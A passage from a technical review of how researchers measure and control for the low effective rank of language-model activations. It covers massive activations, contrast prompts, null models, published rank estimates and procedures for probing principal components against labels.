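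| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its default settings, one token per text produced almost all of PC1's dominance. Llama's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, puts a marker at the start of every text by default, and the extreme values occur at that marker. Without the marker, dropping the first position still left PC1 with 91% of the variance, so large values must have appeared at other positions too.

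The Gemma row may reflect how the software padded short texts. If it padded them on the left, the start marker would rarely be in the first slot. Dropping all special markers, wherever they were, lowered PC1's share to 14.9%, and running the model without a start marker gave 8.8%. Someone who dropped only the first slot would wrongly conclude that extreme tokens had little to do with the low rank.

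Dropping tokens by the length of their activation vectors avoids these problems. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed tokens whose vectors were more than 5, 10 or 20 times as long as the median. At layer 7, all three cutoffs removed 0.8% of the tokens, or about one per 128-token text, and lowered PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. By the formula above, the removed tokens must lie about 200 times as far from the mean of the ordinary tokens as a typical ordinary token does. The choice of cutoff can matter, though. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left PC1 with 75% of the variance, while a cutoff of 5 reduced its share to 8%. Looking at the distribution of lengths first can help in choosing a cutoff.

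PC1's share also depends on text length. If every text contains the same number of extreme tokens, making the texts four times as long divides p by four. In Pythia-160M with 128-token texts, PC1 held 87.6% of the variance, about 7.1 times as much as all other components combined. Dividing this ratio by 4 and by 16 predicts shares of 64% for 512-token texts and 31% for 2,049-token texts, and Delisle and Tan measured 67% and 33%. The same model therefore has a stable rank of 1.1 with 128-token texts and 3.0 with 2,049-token texts.

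Rescaling all tokens' activation vectors to a similar length is another useful check, partly because each layer of the model normalises the residual stream in this way before using it. In Pythia-160M, PC1 held 64% of the variance after the last layer but only 6% after the final normalisation.

Removing the extreme tokens lowers PC1's share and makes the rest of the spectrum visible, but the remaining activations may still have low effective rank. A PC1 share of 2.9% still gives a stable rank of only about 34 in a model with 4,096 units. The effective rank of the remaining activations therefore has to be measured separately.

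### Why Qwen-2.5-7B resists a simple verdict

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance hardly changed when Delisle and Tan dropped the first position, but when a share is this close to 100%, a small change in it can reflect a large change in PC1's variance. With all tokens, PC1 had about 770 times the variance of the other components combined. Without the first position, it had about 310 times as much, so it still dominated the spectrum. If the variance outside PC1 stayed roughly the same, the first tokens had accounted for about 60% of PC1's variance.

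Low rank counts as induced by the measurement if choosing different tokens removes it. The low rank in Qwen-2.5-7B looks intrinsic when tokens are chosen by position, but it would probably look induced if they were chosen by activation size, given what happened in Qwen3-8B. Neither label is satisfactory, because the model relies on the extreme activation values.

Massive activations matter because they help mark a token as an attention sink, a token that attracts attention but usually adds little to the output. Each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read, even when none of them is relevant. In that case, trained models often put the weight on a sink.

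Delisle and Tan tested how much the models depend on PC1 by changing activations while the models ran. They measured the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. In Qwen-2.5-7B, setting every token's PC1 coordinate to the overall average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same with PC2 or a random direction changed it by less than 0.01. In Llama-3.1-8B, using the overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but using the average for each token's position left it at 2.60. Later layers in Llama therefore seem to depend on PC1 only for what a token's position determines. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position averages still raised the loss to 4.44, which is consistent with extreme values appearing at different positions in different texts.

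Replacing a coordinate with its average is a crude test here. A few extreme tokens pull the average far from the values of ordinary tokens, so the replacement also shifts every ordinary token. Delisle and Tan also ran a cleaner test, removing the PC1 direction from the output of a single early MLP layer. The loss rose from 2.58 to 10.11 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.60 to 10.91 in Llama-3.1-8B, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Restoring the PC1 coordinate at the middle layer did not reverse the increase, presumably because the layers in between also depend on it.

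Qwen-2.5-7B has learned a real signal that lies along one direction and marks a few extreme tokens. This signal dominates the variance, but that isn't evidence that ordinary tokens vary in only a few directions. A single effective rank can't convey both facts, so it is better to report one value with the extreme tokens and one without.

Results from vision models support this separation. In DINOv2, a transformer that processes images in patches, PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance among patches. Delisle and Tan also added a register, an extra token that carries no image content, and redirected the output of 50 neurons to it. PC1's share among the patches fell to 4% without retraining. The extreme values still existed, but they no longer affected the activations that describe the image.

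Ignoring the distinction can make an analysis look much better than it is. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large learned set. Those that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. To address this, they removed PC1 before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important learned directions that reappeared when training was repeated from a different random start from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Pythia-160M, removing one component raised the share from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 brought little further gain, so PC1 alone caused the instability.

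### Narrow inputs

Similar inputs can produce a low effective rank without any extreme values. Gao and Ganguli's neuronal task complexity is an upper bound on the dimensionality that a task can reveal, and Gao, Trautmann and colleagues explain where the bound comes from in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (2017). Suppose a monkey's reach lasts for a time T. The neural activity, averaged over many repetitions, traces a path through a space with one axis per neuron. The activity needs roughly a time τ, the autocorrelation time, to change enough for the path to turn in a new direction, so the path can explore only about T/τ dimensions. For their definition of τ, the exact bound is √(2/π) × T/τ, or about 0.8 T/τ. If τ were 100 milliseconds, a reach of 600 milliseconds could show at most about five dimensions, however many neurons were recorded.

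When the monkey reaches in several directions, the angle of the reach limits the activity in the same way. The bound is then proportional to T/τ times the range of angles divided by the change in angle that appreciably alters the activity. Measured dimensionality can be very low. In one of the 20 experiments that Gao and colleagues surveyed, two dimensions captured a large share of the variance of 632 neurons.

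If the measured dimensionality is close to the bound, the task limits it. If it is far below the bound, the task can't fully explain the low value, and the circuit itself probably restricts the activity.

The theorem concerns quantities that vary smoothly, such as time and angle, but one can do a similar count for prompts. Suppose a researcher fills three slots in a template with ten options each, which gives 1,000 prompts. If the slots' effects on the activations add up, the centred activation matrix has rank at most 3 × 9 = 27. Interactions between the slots could raise the rank to 999. A measured effective rank of 20 would be unremarkable in the additive case, even with 1,000 rows.

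#### Contrast prompts

The narrowest common design uses two classes of prompts that differ in one respect. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, for example, compare a model's activations on true and false statements. They subtract one class's mean activation from the other's and add the resulting vector to the activations to steer the model. This vector is the d of the formula above. With equal numbers in each class, p is ½, and the classes add a rank-one term

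¼ ddᵀ

to the covariance matrix, with a variance of |d|²/4 along d.

The difference between the class means, d, can be enough to make PC1 the direction that separates the classes. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and two equally common classes, and that within each class every unit varies independently with a variance of 1. If |d| is 20, the variance along d is 1 + 100 = 101, compared with 1 in every other direction, so PC1 lies along d. The class means are at −10 and +10 on PC1, with a standard deviation of 1 around each, so a probe on PC1 alone makes almost no errors. PC1 holds only 9% of the variance. If |d| is 200, it holds 91% and the participation ratio is about 1.2, although the activations within each class still vary equally in all 1,000 directions.

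The separation between the classes is a property of the model, because another model might give both classes the same mean. But the researcher builds in the label's rank among the components by choosing a contrast set. This removes most other sources of variation and, by splitting the examples evenly between the classes, gives the label the largest possible weight, since p(1 − p) is greatest at p = ½, where p is the fraction of examples in one class.

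Two quick checks need no new inputs. The first is to subtract each class's mean from its rows and recompute the spectrum, which removes the rank-one term and leaves W. If the effective rank rises sharply, the contrast between the classes caused the low value. The second is to change the balance of the classes. A 90:10 mixture should reduce the rank-one term by 64%, from 0.25|d|² to 0.09|d|².

#### Broader inputs

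A stronger control is to run the model on a wide range of text and project the new activations onto the original components. The researcher keeps the PC1 direction from the contrast set, calculates how much of the new variance lies along it, and checks whether it still predicts the label where the label applies. Recomputing the components would not test the original direction, because the new PC1 may be unrelated to it.

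In the example with |d| = 200, suppose that one class makes up 1% of the broad text and everything else has the mean of the other class. The classes then add a variance of about 396 along d instead of 10,000. If other sources in the broad text add a total variance of 100,000, the old PC1 holds roughly 0.4% of the variance. It may still predict the label well, but it would no longer be evidence that the layer has low effective rank.

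Comparing whole subspaces needs a measure of how far two sets of components agree. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, use one that works for any two covariance matrices C₁ and C₂:

tr(C₁C₂) / √(tr(C₁²) tr(C₂²)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is 1 if the matrices are proportional and 0 if the variances have no directions in common. Two unrelated sets of components overlap a little by chance. The expected value is then the geometric mean of the two participation ratios divided by the number of units. For a layer of 4,096 units and participation ratios of 50, this is about 0.012. A value far above that indicates that the narrow and the broad inputs vary along some of the same directions.

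Broadening the inputs can lower the effective rank. English prose and computer code have different mean activations, so mixing them adds a rank-one term to the covariance, just as mixing two classes of prompts does. If the difference between the means is large enough, the mixture can have a lower effective rank than either part. With k groups, the differences between means add at most k − 1 dimensions. Effective rank is therefore worth measuring within each type of text as well as across the whole collection.

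### What null models can exclude

The controls described so far change the data. A null model instead shows what result the measurement would give if the structure of interest were absent. How useful it is depends on which features of the real data it keeps.

#### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one and receives the same inputs, but its weights still have their random starting values. Delisle and Tan compared trained and untrained versions of Pythia-160M. In three untrained networks, PC1 accounted for about 4–5% of the variance at every layer. In the trained model, PC1's share was 5% for the starting vectors, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3, counting layers from zero. It stayed above 90% until layer 7.

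The trained and untrained networks had the same architecture and inputs, so these alone can't explain the dominant PC1, and training must have produced it. This doesn't show that the low rank is intrinsic, because training also creates massive activations, and PC1's share in this same model fell to 33% with longer texts. Comparing the model with an untrained network can't show whether the low rank comes from a few extreme tokens or from a restriction on all tokens.

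The 4–5% in the untrained networks probably reflects word frequency. Before training, the vectors of different tokens are random and have similar lengths, so a token that makes up 5% of the text adds about 5% of the total variance along its own direction, by the formula for a displaced group. Even the baseline depends on the inputs, so the two networks need to be run on the same text.

#### Random vectors of the same length

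A small sample gives a low effective rank even for pure noise, and the simplest way to test for this is to run the same calculation on noise. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko did this with gradients, not activations. Gradients describe how a model's weights should change to improve at a task. They had only a few dozen gradients per task, each with a vast number of coordinates, and the estimated ranks ranged from single digits to the low teens. They then replaced every gradient with a random vector of the same length and repeated the estimate. The measured rank in the MLP weights was clearly below that of the random vectors for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but nearly the same for one with 7 billion.

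One can't tell from a sample of that size whether the 7-billion-parameter model's gradients have low-rank structure. The 3-billion-parameter result is evidence of such structure, because random vectors of the same number and length gave a higher rank.

The same test works for activations, but it doesn't detect massive activations. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 rows are 200 times as long as the others. In the real data, these rows share one direction and give a participation ratio close to 1. In the control, they point in 80 unrelated directions and give a participation ratio of nearly 80. The real data therefore pass the test easily, even though a few extreme tokens cause the low rank, because the test rules out only sampling noise.

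#### Surrogate data

Surrogate data are artificial data that keep some simple statistics of a recording and are otherwise as random as possible. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a version for neural recordings whose three axes are time, neuron and experimental condition. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* (Li, 2018) lists the simple statistics as the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time and the correlation of signals across neurons. If a pattern is as strong in the surrogates as in the recording, these statistics are enough to explain it.

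*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applied the method to recordings from people with paralysis, to test whether rotating patterns of activity were more than a by-product of smoothness and correlation. The concern is that a search through complex, high-dimensional data can find all sorts of patterns by chance.

Whether surrogate data can test for low effective rank depends on which covariances they keep. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes three kinds of surrogate, all of which keep the means. The first also keeps the covariance across times, the second adds the covariance across neurons, and the third adds the covariance across stimuli. The eigenvalues of the covariance across neurons form the spectrum, so surrogates that keep this covariance have, on average, the same spectrum as the recording and nearly the same effective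 rank. The second and third kinds can test for rotations, but they can't test whether a low effective rank is surprising. The first kind can, and it shows how much of the low rank would arise from smoothness alone.

When the rows of an activation matrix have no order in time, a simpler surrogate is to shuffle each column separately, which keeps every unit's values but destroys the correlations between units. If the effective rank stays low, it is low because a few units have large variances. If it rises, the original rank was low because units vary together, possibly because the same few tokens have extreme values in several of them.

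A result can also fail to beat the surrogates because there is too little data. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotations in neural activity were significant against surrogates, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the smaller number of muscle signals. The smaller sample was too weak to show the rotations present in the full recording.

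#### Random recurrent networks

Zhao and colleagues tested whether low dimensionality in the brain requires special wiring. They combined theory with simulations of 800 randomly connected model neurons with constant random inputs. They compared the participation ratio of the simulated activity with that of recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions. For time windows longer than the autocorrelation time, the simulated values were as low as the recorded ones. For shorter windows the simulated values were higher, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to details of single neurons that the model leaves out.

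The match shows that low dimensionality doesn't require specially organised connections. It doesn't show that the brain's connections are random, because at these window lengths almost any network would match. For windows much longer than τ, the theory of Zhao and colleagues implies

1/measured ≈ 1/long-run + τ/T,

where "long-run" is the participation ratio for an unlimited recording. This has the same form as the correction for too few inputs, with T/τ as the number of independent samples. A typical reach gives a T/τ of about 10. A network with a long-run value of 20 would then measure 6.7, and one with an unlimited long-run value would measure 10. Zhao and colleagues report that the possible values span only about three dimensions and barely differ from those for neurons that don't interact at all.

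They recommend measuring dimensionality over several window lengths and comparing activity between contexts. In their networks, stronger inputs changed the directions of the fluctuations much more than they changed the similarity of the average responses. If a real circuit kept the same directions in both contexts, it would differ from the random model in a way the participation ratio can't detect. This is another reason to check whether a model's activations keep the same components across inputs, not just the same number of them.

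### The controls in order

The order of the steps matters because a problem at an early step can distort the later ones. For instance, massive activations would produce a large difference between a trained and an untrained network regardless of the other tokens' activations.

1. Increase the number of rows, and compare the result with random vectors of the same lengths. If the estimate keeps rising or matches the random vectors, the sample is too small for any verdict. If it levels off below them, sampling noise is not the explanation.
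2. Drop the tokens with extreme lengths, wherever they occur, and recompute the components. If the effective rank rises sharply, massive activations induced the low value. They may still matter to the model, so report the rank with and without them. If it stays low, the restriction applies to ordinary tokens too.
3. Standardise the units or shuffle each column. If standardising removes the low rank and shuffling preserves it, a few units with large variances are responsible, and the low rank is induced by scaling. If it survives standardising but not shuffling, it comes from units that vary together.
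4. Subtract the mean of each class or type of text. If the low rank disappears, differences between groups produced it, and a label that matches PC1 may do so by construction. If it remains, the activations are also restricted within groups.
5. Run the model on broader inputs and apply the original components to them. If these components lose most of their share of the variance and the effective rank rises within each type of text, the narrow inputs induced the low rank. It may still be a dependable property for that narrow use. If the components keep their share, the low rank is intrinsic over the range of inputs tested.
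6. Run an untrained network of the same architecture on the same inputs. If its effective rank is just as low, the architecture and the inputs are enough to explain the result, and it is no evidence of anything learned. If its effective rank is much higher, training produced the low rank that survived the earlier steps.

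## How low is the effective rank of language-model activations?

Published estimates of effective rank for language models of similar size range from a single dimension to about 90% of the layer's width. Most of that spread comes from where researchers recorded the activations, which formula they used and how they treated extreme tokens.

### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

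Wang and colleagues made the largest of these measurements. At each place they studied, they collected 10 million activation vectors, removed those whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average, subtracted the mean, and computed the entropy rank.

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates. At layer 15, near the middle of the network, the attention output had an entropy rank of about 2,520, or 62% of 4,096. The residual stream had an entropy rank of about 3,610, or 88%, and MLP outputs were close to 90%. These values changed little with depth. Attention outputs had an entropy rank of 2,351 at layer 7 and 2,654 at layer 23, while the residual stream stayed between 3,600 and 3,700. Sampling noise can't explain the gap between attention outputs and the residual stream, because the attention-output values from five separate samples of 10 million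 tokens had a standard deviation of only 0.4.

The pattern is less regular in the middle layers of other models. SlimPajama is a large collection of mostly English text. The percentages are relative to the model's width.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SlimPajama | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, SlimPajama | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
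| Pythia-2.8B, SlimPajama | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, SlimPajama | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

Attention outputs have a lower entropy rank than MLP outputs in every row. Their entropy rank is usually lower than the residual stream's too, except in Qwen3-4B and in Qwen3-8B on code. The residual stream of Qwen3-8B has an entropy rank of 77% on Chinese text but 49% on code, so "around 90%" is typical but not fixed by the architecture.

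The low Qwen figures may be due to extreme tokens that the five-standard-deviation rule failed to remove. Very long vectors inflate the standard deviation, which raises the cutoff for all the others. If most vectors have length 10 and one in 1,000 has length 10,000, the standard deviation of the lengths is about 316 and the cutoff is about 1,600. A vector of length 1,000 would then stay in the data, although it is 100 times as long as a typical one. If one in 1,000 vectors had length 1,000, and these all pointed the same way, they would add about ten times the variance of all the ordinary vectors combined.

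The effective rank of attention outputs is low only by comparison. An entropy rank of 2,520 means that the singular values have the same entropy as 2,520 equal ones, and that is far too many directions to examine one by one. The other directions also carry some variance. In the attention output, 74.7% of the singular values exceeded 1% of the largest, a cutoff that matches the precision of the bfloat16 number format. For MLP outputs and the residual stream, all of them did. A participation ratio for the same activations would be lower.

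### How many components the predictions need

Wang and colleagues also tested how many components the model needs in order to predict text. They replaced the activation at one place with its projection onto the first k components, let the model finish its computation and measured the loss. The fraction of loss recovered is

(L₀ − Lₖ) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal loss, L₀ is the loss when the activation is set to zero and Lₖ is the loss with k components. Recovering 99% at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B took 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. In numbers of components, that is about 1,600, 3,900 and 3,970.

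The three percentages use different scales because L₀ depends on which activations are zeroed. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing one attention output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. If the normal loss were 2.6, and zeroing raised it to 12.6 for the residual stream and 2.7 for the attention output, recovering 99% would mean coming within 0.1 of the normal loss in the first case and within 0.001 in the second. The test is therefore probably stricter for attention outputs, so their lower count is more impressive.

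Because the test adds components in order of variance rather than usefulness, 1,600 is an upper limit on the number of directions it requires, and a better choice of directions might require fewer. The loss is also averaged over ordinary text, so leaving out a component that matters only for rare inputs could have little effect on it.

The figures for the other two places show that directions with little variance can still matter to the model. After 3,800 components of the residual stream, the next hundred or so still improve the predictions noticeably. Extreme tokens may account for some of this. If the researchers left them out when finding the components but kept them when measuring the loss, the direction of the extreme values could be among the last components, and the model would lack those values until almost every component was restored. Delisle and Tan found that Llama-3.1-8B depends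 heavily on these values. This explanation is less convincing for the MLP output at layer 15, since the extreme values come mainly from early MLP layers.

### How the output matrix lowers the rank

Each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B produces 128 numbers per token, so one head's contribution to the residual stream has rank at most 128. The 32 heads together produce 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, so their combined output could have full rank. Wang and colleagues separated the heads' computation from the effect of the output matrix to find out why the effective rank is lower.

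Let Z be the matrix of all the heads' results side by side, with one row per token, and let W be the output matrix, so that the attention output is O = ZW. For any direction e of length 1 in the output, with v as the vector We scaled to length 1,

Var(Oe) = Var(Zv) × |We|².

Var(Zv) is the heads' contribution and |We|² is the matrix's. Among the top components, O's spectrum closely follows the heads' contribution. In the tail, the matrix mainly determines the spectrum, because |We|² becomes small although the heads still vary.

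Overlap between heads would produce this pattern. Suppose a toy layer has two output coordinates and two heads that each produce one number. Head 1 writes along (1, 0) and head 2 writes along (0.995, 0.1), about 6 degrees away. If the heads' numbers are independent with variance 1, Z has two equal variances and an entropy rank of 2, while the output has variances of 1.995 and 0.005 and an entropy rank of about 1.2. Neither head is redundant, because their numbers are unrelated, but their outputs lie mostly along the same line. Wang and colleagues observed that W shrinks many directions. Overlap among many heads would have this effect, but a matrix can also shrink directions because some heads write weakly.

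When activations have low effective rank, many of a sparse autoencoder's learned directions end up "dead", meaning that they never become active. In autoencoders with 32,768 learned directions, 32 of them active at a time, 80% of the directions were dead for the attention output at layer 15, compared with 46% for the residual stream. In a similar autoencoder for the attention output with 50 active directions, initializing every direction inside the subspace of the top 768 principal components reduced the number of dead directions from about 16,000 to 4. Using a random subspace of the same size made the results worse.

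Effective rank can't be the only cause of dead directions, however. The residual stream has almost the same entropy rank at layers 15 and 23 (3,611 and 3,634), but with 32 active directions, the share of dead directions was 46% at one layer and 0.3% at the other. Wang and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

### One component or two thousand?

*Model Internal Sleuthing* gives very different figures for the residual stream. It counts the principal components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance in activations. These activations are taken at the last token of each noun, verb and adjective in a set of English sentences, about 55,000 words in all.

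| Model | Width | 50%, middle layer | 90%, first layer | 90%, middle layer | 90%, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

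One component holds at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B. The entropy rank of the residual stream in the smaller Pythia-2.8B is 91% of the width, and the two results can both be correct.

#### The formula

A threshold count and an entropy rank can differ by thousands for the same spectrum. Suppose that PC1 holds 90% of the variance in a layer of 4,096 units and the other 4,095 components share the rest equally. The 90% threshold count is 1, while the entropy rank is about 3,390, or 83% of the width. PC1 would have to hold a much larger share to bring the entropy rank down to about 490, namely 99.9% of the variance.

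For Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of formula explains most of the difference between the two papers. The middle-layer counts in *Model Internal Sleuthing* are 240 components for half the variance, 727 for 70% and 2,051 for 90%. If the components within each of these ranges had equal variance, the entropy rank would be about 3,360, or 82% of the width, not far from the 3,611 (88%) that Wang and colleagues measured.

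#### Extreme tokens

The counts of 1 come from models with massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* evidently kept these activations in the data, while Wang and colleagues removed the longest vectors before computing anything.

The choice of tokens probably matters too. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no start marker by default, so a noun or verb that opens a sentence occupies the first position, where activations often have extreme values. Even a small share of such words would dominate the variance.

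In Llama, the extreme values fall on the start marker, which isn't one of the sampled words. This would explain why the largest activation in the paper's Llama data was only 30–40. When Delisle and Tan kept the marker, PC1 dominated the same model, so the result of "hundreds of components" for Llama depends on leaving out a token that another researcher might include.

The other components persist in the models that collapse. In Pythia-6.9B, the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance falls from 1,952 in the first layer to 1 in the middle, then rises to 1,925 at the end. The simplest explanation is that a few enormous values enter the residual stream and later layers cancel them, while the ordinary variation remains throughout. In the same middle layer, a linear probe given the full activation identified a word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*) 86.5% of the time from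 thousands of options, which a single coordinate could hardly support.

#### Centring

Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the mean, but a researcher who applies singular value decomposition directly to the raw activations can easily skip this step. A large mean could then produce a count of 1 even without extreme tokens.

Centring can't remove massive activations that occur on only a few tokens, though. If a unit has the value 8,000 for every token, subtracting the mean sets it to zero. If it has that value for one token in 100 and zero for the rest, the mean is only 80, and subtracting it leaves nearly all the variance. Since the collapse in *Model Internal Sleuthing* occurs in the models with outliers, a missing centring step is unlikely to be its main cause.

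Judging from these two papers, the residual-stream activations of ordinary tokens in a large language model usually vary in thousands of directions, and attention outputs vary in somewhat fewer. Reports that activations vary in only one or two dimensions mostly describe a few extreme tokens.

### The tokens of one prompt

Some papers measure the effective rank of activations from a single prompt. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) did this for 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. At each layer, he subtracted the average activation over the prompt's T tokens and computed the covariance between every pair of tokens across the units. He then calculated the effective rank of the resulting T × T matrix from the entropy of its eigenvalues.

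If H is the centred activation matrix for the prompt, Eliasof used HHᵀ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix HᵀH used in principal component analysis. His measure is therefore the entropy of the variances for an activation matrix whose rows all come from one prompt. It can't exceed T − 1, because centring removes one dimension.

In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum between the first and last layers and then rose. This pattern developed during training. Eliasof interprets it to mean that the model compresses the prompt into a shared representation and then compares the answers. As support, he found that keeping only the top quarter or half of the token-space components around the minimum disrupted the relationships between the answer options in later layers more than doing the same three layers earlier or later.

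Massive activations could produce much of the same curve, since they also appear after the early layers and fade near the end. In a 100-token prompt, a single outlier lowers the effective rank to about 1.1 if it lies 100 times as far from the other tokens as they typically lie from their own average. Eliasof also considers a version that gives all the token vectors the same length, which is less sensitive to such outliers. Repeating the measurement without the extreme tokens would show how much compression remains among the rest.

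A low rank within each prompt says little about the rank across prompts. If every prompt has the same number of tokens, the covariance matrix for the pooled tokens is

C = average within-prompt covariance + covariance of the prompt means.

An average of low-rank matrices can have a high rank. If the tokens of each prompt varied along only five directions, but those five were different for each of 800 prompts, the pooled activations would vary along 4,000 directions. If the five were the same for every prompt, the average would stay at rank 5, and any further dimensions would have to come from differences between the prompt means. Comparing the top components of several prompts would distinguish these cases. Massive activations belong to the second case, because they tend to occur in the same few units regardless of the text.

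*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* argues that residual connections generically prevent rank collapse. Eliasof's result is compatible with this argument, because a soft count can fall temporarily while many small differences between the tokens remain.

### Logits across prompts and continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a matrix of logits rather than internal activations. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Each row of the matrix corresponds to a "history", such as a prompt. Each column corresponds to a "future", which is a possible continuation, paired with a candidate next token. The entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

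The matrices covered up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, with 50 likely tokens per future. The singular values approximately followed a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, α was about 0.536 and changed little as the matrix grew. For an untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, α was about 0.374.

The threshold is α = ½ because the squared singular values are proportional to i^(−2α), and their sum stays finite only if 2α is greater than 1. Above ½, a fixed number of components is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix becomes. Below ½, the number of components needed for a sufficiently accurate approximation grows in proportion to the matrix's size. Golowich and colleagues call the trained model's matrix approximately low-rank in this sense.

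When α is only slightly above ½, the fixed number of components can be enormous. If the power law held exactly for an infinite matrix with α = 0.536, capturing 90% of the sum of squared singular values would take tens of trillions of components. For a matrix with 10,000 singular values, it would take about 2,600, and the entropy rank would be about 7,100, or 71% of the maximum. The share for Llama's attention outputs is lower, at 62%. With the untrained model's exponent, the entropy rank would be 88% of the maximum, so training does concentrate the spectrum. But "low rank" here describes how the approximation scales with matrix size.

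A model computes the logits for a single next token as a linear function of its last activation, so their rank can't exceed the model's width. This well-known limit doesn't imply the result, because it applies separately to each future. With thousands of futures, the combined limit is the width multiplied by the number of futures, which is far more than the number of rows and so doesn't restrict the rank.

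The rank of the logit matrix therefore constrains activations only to a limited extent. If the matrix had an exact rank of R, then after any one fixed future, the part of the last layer's activation that affects the logits could vary across histories along at most R directions. These directions could differ between futures, so the last layer's activations over many inputs could still span all of that layer's dimensions. The middle layers are even less constrained, since they can carry information that never affects any of the measured logits.

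## How are principal components probed against a label or a score?

To find which principal components of a layer's activations carry information about a label or a score, researchers train linear probes on different sets of components and compare how well they predict that label or score on new examples. A label is a class, such as true or false for a statement, and a score is a number, such as a person's year of birth. The probes are needed because the spectrum of the activations doesn't show which components carry this information. Noise, scaling and the probe's settings can each change the answer, so much of the procedure consists of comparisons that guard against these effects.

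### The procedure

It is best to deal with extreme tokens and narrow inputs first, because they affect which direction becomes PC1.

1. Split the examples into a training set and a test set by source. Everything from one document, template or person goes into the same set.
2. Fit the components on the training activations, without using the labels. Subtract the training mean from the test activations and project them onto the same components.
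3. Train a separate probe on each single component.
4. Train top-k probes, which use only the first k components, for a range of k such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 200 and 1,000.
5. For each k, train a tail probe, which uses only the components after the first k.
6. Train a probe on the full activations. Train others on random k-dimensional subspaces, and repeat the main probes with shuffled labels.
7. Choose every setting within the training set, then test each probe once. Report the test results with intervals, including one for the difference between each probe and the full one.

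If the data are split by row, examples from the same source can end up in both the training and test sets, and a probe can score higher by using features specific to that source. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the language of mathematics problems that each appeared in eleven languages. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts, or folds, and tests on each part after training on the other four. They kept all eleven versions of a problem in the same fold.

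A stricter split holds out a whole range of the score. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama-2 models. They note that such a probe could succeed even if the model only had a separate direction for each country, because the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the training data. When they held out one country at a time, the error of the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe still located places in the held-out countries much better than chance, but some of its original accuracy depended on seeing other places in the same country.

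The components, like the probe, need to be fitted without the test data, even though fitting them doesn't use labels. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) fits its directions, denoising components and scaling on the training folds only.

Confidence intervals should also account for rows that come from the same source. One test fold of Punglia and colleagues' data has 50 problems in eleven languages, or 550 rows. If a probe is right 90% of the time, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points when the rows are independent, but 4.2 points when the probe gets all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong. Resampling whole problems gives a suitable interval in either case. Punglia and colleagues did this when they compared the models' written answers under different conditions. They resampled the 250 problems 4,000 times, keeping all languages and conditions of a problem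 together.

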